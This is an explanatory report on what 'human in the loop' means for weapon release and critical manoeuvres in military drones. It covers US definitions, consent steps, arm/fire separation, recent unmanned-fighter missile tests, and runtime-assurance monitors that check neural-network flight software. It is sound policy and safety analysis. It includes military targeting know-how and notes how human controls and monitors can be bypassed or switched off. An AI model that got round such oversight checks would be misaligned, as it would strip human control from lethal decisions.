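# Human-in-the-loop requirements for weapon release and critical manoeuvres in military unmanned systems

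## What a human in the loop is asked to decide

Military unmanned systems are aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels that carry no crew. Many carry weapons, and others are themselves weapons, such as loitering munitions, which wait over an area and destroy themselves in striking a target. Because nobody on board can hold fire, governments and manufacturers often answer concerns about these systems by saying that a human stays "in the loop", meaning that the system cannot take a given action until a person approves it. An attack involves several actions that a person might approve, so the meaning of the phrase depends on which action requires approval.

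Suppose an armed unmanned aircraft patrols a road behind enemy lines. A commander has set the area, the hours and the kind of object the crew may attack, such as missile launchers. The aircraft flies there on autopilot. Its software detects a long vehicle under some trees and marks it on a screen at a distant ground station. An operator judges whether the vehicle is a launcher and whether to attack it. Someone then gives release consent, which permits the shot. The missile needs perhaps half a minute to arrive, and if a bus appears in that time, someone may still be able to steer the missile into a field. People can therefore decide on the area, the target, the release and the abort. They might make all four decisions or only the first, and the term "human in the loop" could describe either arrangement.

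A strike in Ukraine shows how hard it can be to tell who made even one of these decisions. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India, relaying a *New York Times* investigation, reports that operators directed the drone towards the station and that its software then selected a specific object there, probably the propane tanks. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with software that appeared to recognise targets by sight. The account comes from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic examiners, without Russian confirmation. Even if every detail is right, who selected the target depends on what counts as the target. If it was the gas station, a person selected it and the software only found an aim point, but if it was the tanks, the software selected it.

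### The kill chain and the loop

Armed forces divide an attack into steps that they call the kill chain. The Mitchell Institute (2023), an American air-power think tank, lists them as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A force finds something, identifies and locates it, keeps track of it, decides what to do about it, attacks it and checks the result. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), the list grew out of a 1996 speech in which the US Air Force's chief of staff predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the earth's surface, and "engage" and "assess" were added later.

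A machine can do any of these steps alone, or do part of one and wait. With a human *in* the loop, it waits for approval. With a human *on* the loop, it goes ahead unless a supervising person intervenes. With a human *out of* the loop, it goes ahead and no person has the job of approving or stopping it. The patrol aircraft could combine all three. Its software could search the road unsupervised, keep the camera on the launcher unless the operator moves it, and fire only after the operator agrees. The terms convey little unless the speaker names the step they apply to, and Outlook India notes that they are terms of debate, not agreed legal classes.

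### Three American categories

The most widely cited official definitions are in the glossary of the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). They classify weapons by the operator's role in targeting and do not use the term "loop". The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, but the definitions here are from the 2023 text. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, matches each category with a loop term in its *Defense Primer* (2026), roughly as follows.

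| US category | What defines it | Loop term usually attached |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon system | The system is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected | In the loop |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The system can select and engage targets by itself, and an operator can intervene and halt engagements | On the loop |
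| Autonomous weapon system | Once activated, the system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator | Out of the loop |

The match is loose, especially in the top row. The semi-autonomous category includes "fire and forget" missiles, some of which lock on to a target only after launch. For example, the crew select a group of tanks and fire in their direction. Near the end of the flight, the missile's seeker switches on and homes in on what it detects, without a person approving the final lock. The crew are supposed to use launch tactics that make the selected tanks probably the only targets the seeker can pick up. The Department of Defense asks them to maximise that probability, but not to guarantee the result. The Congressional Research Service nevertheless counts fire-and-forget weapons as "in the loop", which is reasonable for the choice of target but not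 for the last seconds of the attack.

The same category lets software decide when to fire, provided that an operator has selected the target. A person who approved the launcher under the trees as a target therefore counts as "in the loop" even if they have no part in deciding when the weapon is released.

A single human decision can also cover many targets if they form a specific target group, which is a discrete group such as a particular flight of aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of ships. A general class does not qualify, so an operator cannot "select" every tank of a given model and leave the weapon to look for them. Some cases fall between the two. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in the law and security policy journal Just Security, describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance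 aircraft saw twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The article finds it uncertain whether the swarm may now hunt for them one by one, and suggests that this would arguably break the link to the original human judgment. Much depends on whether sensors tracked each vehicle as it left the formation. If they did, the swarm would be attacking the tanks that a person selected. If the drones instead search the area for anything that looks like a tank, they are selecting targets by type, which the glossary rules out for a semi-autonomous weapon.

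Lower down the table, the problem is how the categories relate. People ordinarily treat "on the loop" and "out of the loop" as alternatives, but the directive classes operator-supervised systems as one kind of autonomous weapon system. A manufacturer who says that its drone is not autonomous because an operator supervises it therefore contradicts the American definition, though perhaps not the everyday one.

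Weapons in all three categories must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a standard that deliberately sets no fixed level of control. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) says a person may meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The directive's text supports that reading, since it defines weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention and provides a route for approving them. Officials sometimes present the standard as a promise of a human in the loop. In June 2026 a defence official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". This contradicts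 the Congressional Research Service's reading unless "in the loop" means only that somebody, at some point, ordered the weapon into use, which is true of almost any weapon.

### Autonomy belongs to a function

The American definitions of autonomous weapons rest on the operator's part in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the technology is, as the Congressional Research Service points out. An aircraft that takes off, navigates without satellite signals and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon system if a person must select every target. A much cruder machine may be one. For example, Just Security considers the Israeli Harpy drone, which could detect and attack enemy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

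An aircraft may fly itself and recommend targets but still need human consent to fire. Recent Ukrainian systems divide the work roughly this way. In Operation Spiderweb, the June 2025 attack on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final targets on their screens, while the drones could adjust their course after losing the radio link and could identify and prioritise targets by camera. In June 2026, according to Outlook India, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones in which the operator selects the incoming aircraft and gives the command to engage, and the interceptor does most of the rest. Both systems have considerable autonomy after or around the human decision, but, as described, neither selects its own target.

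CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone when it may lie in the software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and commands the drones. CSIS would extend the definition of an autonomous weapon system to any such software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The proposal follows from the directive's test, which concerns the human role. If an assignment goes straight from the software to a weapon, there seems little reason to exclude the software merely because it runs on a server. The case is weaker for a decision aid, meaning software that detects, ranks or recommends and leaves the decision to a person. CSIS forecasts that command software will "soon" select and engage targets with no operator in the loop. Until then, most of this software only gives advice,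 though people may not treat it as advice.

### Movements that matter as much as shots

People who focus on weapon release can overlook the risks of movement. This report uses "critical manoeuvre" to mean a movement in which an error could kill, destroy the vehicle, provoke an opponent or commit the system to an attack. An unmanned boat that turns across the bow of a ferry may kill people without firing a weapon. An aircraft may fly into a hillside, or stray over a border when the other side expects an attack. The term has no legal standing. The glossary of the Department of Defense directive does not define it, and no treaty appears to. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, so an unarmed drone whose course provokes a neighbouring state falls outside the directive's rules on autonomy in weapons, however much of the steering the software did.

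A loitering munition's dive is both a manoeuvre and the weapon release, so an operator who lets the software begin the dive has consented to the attack unless it can still be called off. An armed aircraft raises a milder form of the problem. It may need the operator's consent to fire but not to fly to a firing position, and by the time the operator is asked, the approach may have alerted the enemy and left only a few seconds to answer.

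### What the judgment is for

A person's approval matters legally because the law of armed conflict requires somebody to make certain judgments. Outlook India sets out three duties. Distinction means telling military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and attacking only the military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precautions in attack are the feasible steps that spare civilians, such as checking the target again, waiting for the road to clear, or calling off the attack.

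These duties require different judgements at different points in the patrol. Distinction mostly means deciding whether the vehicle under the trees is a launcher or a timber lorry. Proportionality requires more than a correct identification, because a real launcher may stand beside a clinic, and somebody must weigh the military value of destroying it at that time against the likely harm to civilians. Precautions apply from the planning of the patrol until the last moment at which the missile can still turn away. An operator who sees only a box on a screen and an "approve" button may be well placed to judge distinction but hardly able to judge proportionality.

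The earlier the last human decision comes, the more this judgment depends on prediction. Someone who activates a weapon with a general target profile may not know which object it will strike, or when. Civilians may enter the area after activation, or the software may mistake one vehicle for another. The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, has called for binding rules against unpredictable autonomous weapons for reasons like these. The argument is weaker against a weapon that operates for a few minutes over empty sea than against one that searches a town for an hour, because the person activating the weapon over the sea has far less to predict.

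### What a machine can do and what it may do

Suppose that the patrol aircraft's software could complete the whole attack without help, but its owners require an operator to approve each shot. They can build the requirement into the software, so that no command reaches the missile until the operator consents. Or they can rely on orders alone, instructing the crew never to use the mode in which the software attacks unaided. On an ordinary day the two arrangements would look the same to an observer, but under pressure the order is easier to bypass, because a commander can quickly change it and a tired crew can ignore it. A software lock takes more effort to remove, but only slightly more if it is just a setting in a menu.

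Read literally, the American definitions of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if it is "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. Because the first definition concerns capability and the second purpose, an aircraft that can attack unaided but whose owners intend it never to do so fits both. The Department of Defense partly addresses this by treating a weapon with both modes as autonomous for approval purposes, but that does not cover a weapon whose software could do more than any of its official modes allows. Just Security resolves the conflict by calling a weapon fully autonomous when it is both able and authorised to select and engage targets without a person. This is sensible, but it makes the label depend on an authorisation that outsiders usually cannot see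 and that may change during a war.

According to Just Security, some weapons capable of full autonomy are semi-autonomous in the field only because of doctrine and policy. The weapons it cites differ in how much they could do without an operator. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, yet operators flew them by hand until the final dive. This was a modest restraint, because pursuing a target that someone else has selected is a modest capability. Anduril says its Altius drones could run a whole mission themselves, but their operators reportedly still make the final call.

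The dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish what a human authorised a weapon to do. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and munition, and some analysts concluded that it had acted as a fully autonomous weapon. STM disputes this. A technical inspection could show whether the drone was able to attack alone, but only saved settings and logs could show what its users had set it to do that day.

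## How a person authorises a weapon release

Logs could help settle disputes like the one over the Kargu-2 because an attack usually involves a series of approvals, and each can leave a record. Armed forces name and order the steps differently and keep most of their detailed procedures secret, but the general sequence is public. The example here is again the patrol aircraft that finds a suspected missile launcher under some trees.

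### From detection to impact

The sequence starts when the aircraft's software marks a long, warm shape. The operator at the ground station sees a box around it, perhaps with a label and a confidence score, on video that may be a second or two old. Nobody approves anything at this point, although somebody decided earlier what the software should look for. The sensor recording is kept, and it is far more useful if it shows when the camera captured each image. The US Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021), which gives recommendations to people who buy and design unmanned systems, includes a time stamp on sensor data among its design examples.

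An analyst, the operator or a decision aid then nominates the shape as a target, giving a location, a description and a reason to attack it. Whoever accepts the nomination agrees only that the object deserves a closer look. The target list should show who or what proposed each target, because a few steps later people can mistake a software nomination, including an incorrect one, for a colleague's judgment.

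Positive identification is the judgment that the object really is a launcher and a legitimate target. The box on the screen is not enough to establish this, so the operator may want a second camera angle, a radar track, a report from troops nearby, or ten minutes of watching who walks up to the vehicle. The operator is approving a statement of fact. The video will show what they could see, but not why it convinced them, unless they said so on a recorded line or typed it into a log.

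An operator who has correctly identified a target still needs permission to fire. Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when, where and against whom a force may use weapons, can reserve approval of some attacks, such as those near a hospital, for a senior commander. The guide distinguishes the "command entity", a person with authority over the system, from the "control entity", the human or software that operates it. Before firing, the control entity must validate the target and obtain permission. In one of the guide's examples, the control entity mistakenly requests permission to fire on friendly forces, and the command entity recognises them and refuses.

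The commander who receives such a request should see the picture, the map and an estimate of the likely harm to civilians, since the legal duties apply to this decision too. The commander approves an attack on a stated target under stated conditions. The request and the reply are probably the best record of who decided, because they connect a named person to a particular attack.

Arming makes the weapon able to fire. The operator sees its status change from "safe" to "armed". At this point they have approved a change in the weapon's condition, but not the attack. Release consent comes next and should be the narrowest approval, covering only this weapon and this target at this moment. The operator should have a current picture and the commander's permission in front of them. The log can record to a fraction of a second when somebody pressed the button, and perhaps who had logged in, but not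 whether they studied the picture first.

The weapon often launches as soon as the operator consents, but if the aircraft must first turn or fly closer, the scene can change before launch. It can also change if a weak radio link delays the fire command. The US Department of Defense advises designers to consider limiting how long an undelivered message stays valid and setting a time of validity for every safety-significant command.

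After launch, the weapon's guidance determines how much a person still controls. A laser-guided missile follows a spot of laser light that somebody must hold on the target, so a person keeps choosing the aim point until impact. The AIM-120, an American radar-guided air-to-air missile, flies towards a predicted position, can take corrections from the launching aircraft, and then switches on its own radar. Nobody approves what that radar locks on to in the last seconds, and only some weapons still allow the crew to abort. The records from this stage are whatever the missile transmitted and any video of the impact.

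Public guidance covers records in less detail than controls. For instance, the guide recommends keeping information such as the system's last known state and configuration, but mainly so that the operator can recover from a failure. An investigator would also want to know what was on the operator's screen and for how long, but that information is of little use for restarting a failed aircraft.

### What one consent can cover

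In the simplest case, the operator consents to an attack on one object. What the weapon hits can still depend on whether it follows the object or flies to a position. If the target is a launcher that drives away after the operator consents, a missile tracking it will still strike it, but a bomb steering to coordinates will strike whatever is there when it arrives.

An operator can also authorise an attack on a specific target group, such as six tanks in one formation. The operator then sees all the targets but might not decide which drone attacks which tank, or in what order. Just Security points out that the Pentagon does not say how narrowly such a group must be defined.

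The broadest kind of consent covers any object of a class within an area and a period, for example any air-defence radar that transmits inside a certain square before noon. The person approving this sees the area and the time limits, but possibly no target. Under US definitions, the weapon is then an autonomous weapon system because software selects the individual radar. This classification does not by itself make the attack unlawful or contrary to US policy. The person needs to know what else in the square might resemble an enemy radar, since nobody will check again before impact.

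The 2021 guide allows both narrow and broad consent. Under its main precept on firing, weapons should "only be fired or released with human consent", or with the consent of the control entity if the operator has set or verified the criteria in advance. The control entity can be software, so a program may give the final consent. The US Department of Defense says it prefers human command in decisions to fire, and gives two examples of acceptable practice. In one, a human consents to fire some time after the system has launched. In the other, the launch itself counts as authorisation to engage. The second example would suit a loitering munition that nobody contacts again after take-off, so a system can follow this precept without a human in the loop at the moment of attack.

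Other passages are stricter about artificial intelligence (AI). Under them, the controls for engaging and firing "should not be AI controlled", and AI should have no control over the systems that release or ignite a weapon. One way to reconcile these passages with the main precept is to distinguish AI from simpler software. The guide's criteria for consent by software are simple: a location, a time, an event or a successful change of state. A plain program could check these conditions and fire, while AI would be limited to finding and recommending targets. But if the "event" is an AI classifier reporting a tank, the AI has in effect triggered the shot, even though the plain program fires the weapon.

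A separate precept narrows this gap by limiting autonomy to targets that "have been predefined by an authorized human". Under the accompanying notes, the operator should validate any software-selected target before the system engages it, unless the system has passed the senior review in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The notes also recommend that a human's approval of a target expire after a time that suits the mission.

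### The formation that scatters

In the earlier case of the brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation seen twenty minutes before, the difficulty is deciding whether the approval has expired. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft saw ten tanks on an open road and the commander approved an attack on all ten. In doing so, the commander judged that these were enemy tanks and, perhaps without spelling it out, that an attack on that empty road would put few civilians at risk.

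The tanks then scatter. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in twenty minutes. If nobody watches it, it could be anywhere within a circle of about 20 square kilometres after five minutes, and about 314 square kilometres after twenty. The area grows with the square of the delay until rivers, woods or a lack of fuel limit the tank's movement. This growth is a good reason for consent to expire in minutes rather than hours.

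If the drones search this circle and find twelve tanks, at least two were not in the formation, and the commander's approval does not identify which ones. The extra tanks may be enemy tanks from another unit, which somebody could lawfully decide to attack, or they may be friendly. Limiting the search to a fixed area does not solve the problem, because it restricts where the drones may look without identifying the tanks the commander chose. Just Security adds that if the swarm's attack then violated the laws of war, it is unclear whether or how the commander who approved the original target would bear responsibility.

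Continuous tracking of each tank would preserve the commander's choice of targets, but not the judgment about civilians, which was made when the road was empty. A tank may since have stopped beside a farmhouse, so somebody needs to assess the likely harm again. If the radio link works, the drones can send back a picture of each tank and wait for an answer. This takes some time but lets a person confirm the targets and reassess the harm to civilians.

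Tanks are likely to scatter when they expect an attack, so an approval that lapses if they leave the road would be of little use. The commander can plan for this by approving an attack on the ten tanks wherever they go within, say, five kilometres and twenty-five minutes, provided that the sensors never lose them. The commander could instead approve an attack on any tank in the area during that time, but that would be consent to a class of objects, so the swarm would be operating as an autonomous weapon system and would need to meet the requirements for one.

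Enemy jamming makes the choice harder, because the drones cannot request authorisation again. The US Department of Defense recommends that if communications are lost unexpectedly, the system should not select and engage targets that no human operator had already selected. Under this recommendation, the swarm could attack only the tanks it had tracked throughout. This gives up some of the swarm's military value just when autonomy would help it most. Still, it seems the most defensible reading of the first consent, which would lapse for any tank that the drones had to find again.

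### Why arming and firing take separate acts

The 2021 guide also covers accidents that could fire a weapon without approval, such as a short circuit, a corrupted message or someone operating the wrong switch. Its precepts are recommendations, written when the earlier 2012 version of the directive on autonomous weapons was in force. A programme may depart from them if it records its engineering reasons and the responsible official accepts the added risk.

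The guide advises crews to load and energise weapons "as late as possible in the operational sequence". If no power reaches the firing circuit, an electrical fault during taxiing or refuelling cannot launch a missile. The guide also tells crews to treat an unmanned system as unsafe until they can verify that it is safe, which matters most when an aircraft returns with its weapons still on board.

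To prevent unintended release, designers should require at least two independent messages, first one to arm the weapon and then one to fire it. Each must result from a separate action by the control entity. The system should ignore messages that arrive in the wrong order. Each weapon should respond only to commands that carry its own identifier, so that a command meant for one missile cannot launch another. The source is awkwardly worded on where the messages should come from, but it most likely means that they should not both come from the launching aircraft.

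Some invented numbers show why two messages help. Suppose that a random fault produces a false arm command on one mission in 10,000, and a false fire command equally often. If the two faults have nothing to do with each other, both will occur on the same mission about once in 100 million, and the check on their order rejects some of those cases as well. In general,

P(both faults) = P(first fault) × P(second fault, given the first).

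The benefit depends on the last term staying small. If one software bug or one intruder can produce both messages, that term is close to 1 and the risk rises back towards one in 10,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a separate precept is about minimising it. The US Department of Defense suggests measures such as storing safety-related data in more than one area of memory and comparing the copies before use.

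Requiring separate actions to arm and fire a weapon protects well against a slip, such as an elbow on the console, but poorly against a mistaken belief. An operator who mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher will deliberately arm the missile and then fire it, because both actions follow from the same error. Catching that error takes someone who looks at the evidence afresh, as when a commander recognises friendly forces. Even a second person adds little if they see only what the operator chose to send.

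Separate arm and fire messages are even harder to use with swarms. Forty drones, each with its own identifier, would need eighty messages, more than one operator can sensibly send by hand during an attack, so software would have to generate them from a single human approval. The guide appears to allow this, since the control entity may be software. The "separate actions" would then be steps in a program, which would still stop a corrupted message from setting off a drone but would no longer show that a person had considered each attack.

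### Missile tests with unmanned fighters

Since late 2025, air forces and manufacturers in Turkey, Australia and the United States have announced missile shots from jet-powered unmanned aircraft built to fly with crewed fighters. Their statements vary widely in how much detail they give about human consent to the launches.

The fullest account is of a missile firing by the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing developed with the Royal Australian Air Force. Chen, in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Live Fires Amraam, Secures Follow-On Order*, dates the firing to 8 December 2025. According to Boeing (2025), an operator aboard an E-7A Wedgetail, a crewed radar and command aircraft, took charge of the MQ-28 once it was airborne. A crewed F/A-18F fighter identified and tracked the target, and all three aircraft shared the data. The MQ-28 then adjusted its position, received authorisation from the E-7A and destroyed the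 target with an AIM-120. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) reports that the target was a Phoenix jet-powered drone over the Woomera range in South Australia, but does not mention who authorised the shot.

Boeing calls this an "autonomous weapon engagement", although by its own account people in one crewed aircraft authorised the shot and another crewed aircraft identified the target. The MQ-28 may well have flown the engagement by itself, but Boeing's description fits a human in the loop at release. Boeing does not say whether the person who authorised the shot was the drone's operator or someone more senior, what that person saw, how the authorisation reached the MQ-28, or whether the drone could have fired without it.

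The first American shot came from Anduril's YFQ-44A, one of two designs in the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The service announced the shot on 15 July 2026, but a photograph in its *Test phase* (2026) suggests that it took place on 10 July. The aircraft fired over the Mojave Desert at a "digital" target, which existed only as data. An Air Force spokesperson told Stassis (2026), in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*, that the AIM-120 missile was inert, which presumably means that it had no explosive warhead. The Air Force's chief of staff said in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) that the missile "was tracking the target", presumably meaning simulated target data, since there was no real target aircraft.

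According to an Anduril vice president in *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the company's Lattice software took in a target track, an operator then tasked the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired as instructed. The US Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* (2026) states that the decision to release a weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator". In the same announcement, a general says the aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

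Both statements can be true if the operator's order to engage was itself the release consent and the aircraft handled the remaining steps. That would resemble the guide's option of consent under criteria that an operator has set in advance. How much control this left the operator depends on what the parameters were, how long the aircraft took to fire after receiving the order, and whether it had to wait for a final confirmation. Neither Anduril nor the Air Force has disclosed these details. An order that lets the aircraft manoeuvre for ten minutes and choose when to fire is a much less definite approval than one carried out within two seconds, which is close to pulling a trigger.

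The operator's location is also uncertain. New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* (2026) reports that a supervisor on the ground gave the command to fire. That may be right, but neither the official release nor Anduril's statement includes this detail. Anduril describes the strike as "beyond-line-of-sight", which could refer to the operator's distance from the aircraft or the aircraft's distance from its target. New Atlas also says the onboard computer sought out the target, while Anduril says only that its software "ingested" a track, which another sensor or a simulation could have supplied.

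General Atomics' YFQ-42A, the other CCA design, fired an AIM-120 from an internal weapons bay in November 2026. This target was also digital, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force touts successful CCA live-fire test with General Atomics* (2026). General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Complete Weapons Shot Using YFQ-42 CCA* (2026) does not mention an operator, consent or a target. An Air Force release quoted in Rogoway's *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (2026) said that earlier flights had checked that the aircraft carried out operators' commands precisely. Both American designs were due to take part in the Emerald Flag exercise in December 2026, but the Air Force promised only "limited details" about it.

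A digital target can reasonably test whether a command reaches the missile and whether the missile leaves the aircraft safely. It tests little of the operator's judgment, because the operator has no real object to identify and no bystanders to consider. The Australian test used a real target, but the organisers launched it themselves over a closed range.

Turkey's test is the least informative about consent. Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025) describes how the company's Kizilelma shot down a jet-powered target off the Black Sea port of Sinop on 29 November 2025. The aircraft detected and tracked the target with its own radar, then fired a Gökdoğan, a Turkish beyond-visual-range missile. Baykar does not give the distance of the shot. European Security & Defence (2025) corrects Baykar's claim that no unmanned aircraft had fired at another aircraft before, noting that an American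 MQ-9 Reaper shot down a target drone in November 2017.

Senior Turkish commanders and Baykar's chairman watched the shot from accompanying F-16s. Baykar does not say that they or anyone else, in the air or at a ground station, authorised it. This omission is no evidence that the Kizilelma fired by itself, because a press release meant to advertise a radar and a missile may leave out the crew. Baykar also did not say who authorised the shot in a second test, on 13 July 2026, when the aircraft hit a naval target from more than 120 kilometres away. Baykar's *BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA STRIKES WITH SUPERSONIC MISSILE* (2026) says that the chairman "personally led the test", which could mean that he gave the order to fire or only that he was in charge that day.

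## Which manoeuvres a machine may make without asking

Boeing's account of the Australian missile test mentions authorisation for the MQ-28's shot, but not for the movement that put the aircraft in position. This is unsurprising, because an unmanned aircraft makes thousands of small corrections in a flight, too many for anyone to approve. Its designers and commanders have to decide which movements need a person's approval.

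DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has proposed a division of labour in which a person may choose the strategy, targets and weapons, while the machine handles "details of aircraft maneuver and engagement tactics" (quoted in Moscioni, 2025, *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen*). The possible consequences of those details vary enormously, since they include both lowering the nose to avoid a stall and settling in behind a foreign fighter.

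Two considerations roughly separate such cases: whether a person could answer in time, and whether the answer requires a judgment about law, politics or the worth of a target.

| Manoeuvre | Who decides | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stabilising the vehicle | The machine | Corrections come many times a second, and nobody has a reason to refuse one |
| Avoiding a collision | The machine, sometimes with a human override | Often only seconds remain |
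| Changing route or returning to base | The machine within set limits, or a person choosing among its proposals | Minutes usually remain, but the change may cost the mission something |
| Pursuing another craft closely | Disputed | Software may fly it well, but the other crew may take it for an attack |
| Crossing a border | A person, normally in advance | The consequences are political |
| Making the final attack dive | A person, unless the weapon is an autonomous one | The movement is itself the weapon release |

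Circumstances can shift an item. Returning to base is usually harmless, but not if the aircraft is the only one watching over a convoy.

### How runtime assurance works

Leaving collision avoidance to a machine is harder to defend when the software learned to fly by trial and error in simulation, because engineers cannot check what a large neural network will do in every situation. Runtime assurance is a way round this that uses a separate, simpler monitor to check the software during flight and hand control to a trusted backup when a safety limit is near. The monitor has to detect danger but does not have to choose combat manoeuvres. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that checking the monitor does not get harder as the main software grows more complex.

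The check runs in a cycle:

1. The autonomous controller proposes a command, such as a steep descending turn.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it carried out the command.
3. From that point, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre and checks whether the whole path stays within the limits.
4. If it does, the command goes through unchanged. If it does not, the backup takes over at once, while a recovery is still possible.

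The simulated recovery matters because an aircraft can still be within its limits when it is too late to avoid a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which has not hit the wall yet but cannot stop in time.

In symbols, let *u*<sub>des</sub> be the command that the autonomous controller wants, *u*<sub>b</sub> the backup's command, and *u*<sub>act</sub> the command that reaches the aircraft. Let *m*(*t*) be the safety margin at time *t* on the predicted path, which ends at time *T*. Then:

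*u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>des</sub>, if *m*(*t*) ≥ 0 for every *t* from 0 to *T*

*u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>b</sub>, otherwise

For a height limit, *m*(*t*) is the predicted height minus the lowest permitted height. For two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart, it is the distance between them minus 30. The path must also end in a condition that the aircraft can safely maintain, such as a level circle, because otherwise the prediction might stop a second before the crash.

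The backup is normally a simple controller that engineers have verified beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes that requirement by also checking the backup's path during operation. In the paper's case study on groups of F-16s, the method prevented collisions even though the neural networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

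The standards body ASTM covers a version of this design for aircraft in *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). The standard sets requirements for the safety monitor, the switch, the recovery function and the component that manages their inputs. The design appeals to manufacturers partly because they can revise the complex software after certification with less new approval work. The standard also lets a human serve as the recovery function, which is safe only if the human has enough time to respond.

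### A dive with 2.8 seconds to spare

Suppose that an unmanned aircraft is at 1,500 metres and descending at 150 metres a second. Its floor is 300 metres, because the hills below rise to 200. Pulling out of the dive costs another 700 metres, and half a second passes between the decision to recover and the start of the pull-up. The time left for that decision is

(1,500 − 300 − 700) ÷ 150 − 0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds.

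An operator who needs four seconds to notice the dive, understand it and press a button cannot be the safeguard. The aircraft falls 600 metres while the operator reacts and 75 more during the system delay. It starts to pull up at 825 metres and would level out at 125 metres, which is inside the hill. If the operator's video is also delayed by one second, the aircraft would level out 25 metres below sea level.

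Designers can give a person more time to react by keeping the aircraft higher or farther from others. From 1,675 metres, the operator who needs four seconds would be just quick enough. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety analysis for a two-aircraft formation test, includes buffer space so that a safety pilot on either aircraft could recover. That is reasonable in a test, but a combat aircraft that must always leave room for a slow human gives up much of its ability to fly low or in close formation.

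The monitor also has weaknesses. If ice or battle damage raises the height lost in the pull-up from 700 to 900 metres, the time left falls from 2.8 seconds to 1.5. A monitor still set to 700 metres could act more than a second too late. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. Bad sensor data can be worse than none, since a faulty navigation unit might lead the recovery system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system therefore does not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

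That system shows that runtime assurance can save an aircraft when a human supervisor cannot. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, saw the danger in time but had no control over the student's F-16 and could only call on him by radio to recover, which he did three times. The automatic system took over at about the time of the third call and levelled the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

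A monitor should also not act too early, because people switch off systems that keep interrupting them. One pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the F-16 system off. Its developers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and let pilots interrupt a recovery. They drew on a 1995 study in which pilots dived at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. They concluded that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. In the invented dive, treating the floor as the ground, that means starting the recovery between about 1.3 and 2.8 seconds from now. Commanders of an unmanned aircraft would have the same motive to disable a monitor that kept breaking off attack runs.

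### The pilots aboard the X-62A

The best-documented test of learned software in a fighter had people on board throughout. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 modified so experimental software can fly it. In the first trials, algorithms from four developers flew the aircraft while a safety pilot stood ready to take control (DARPA, 2023). Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which two pilots monitored the aircraft and switched between AI programs. The trials culminated in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16.

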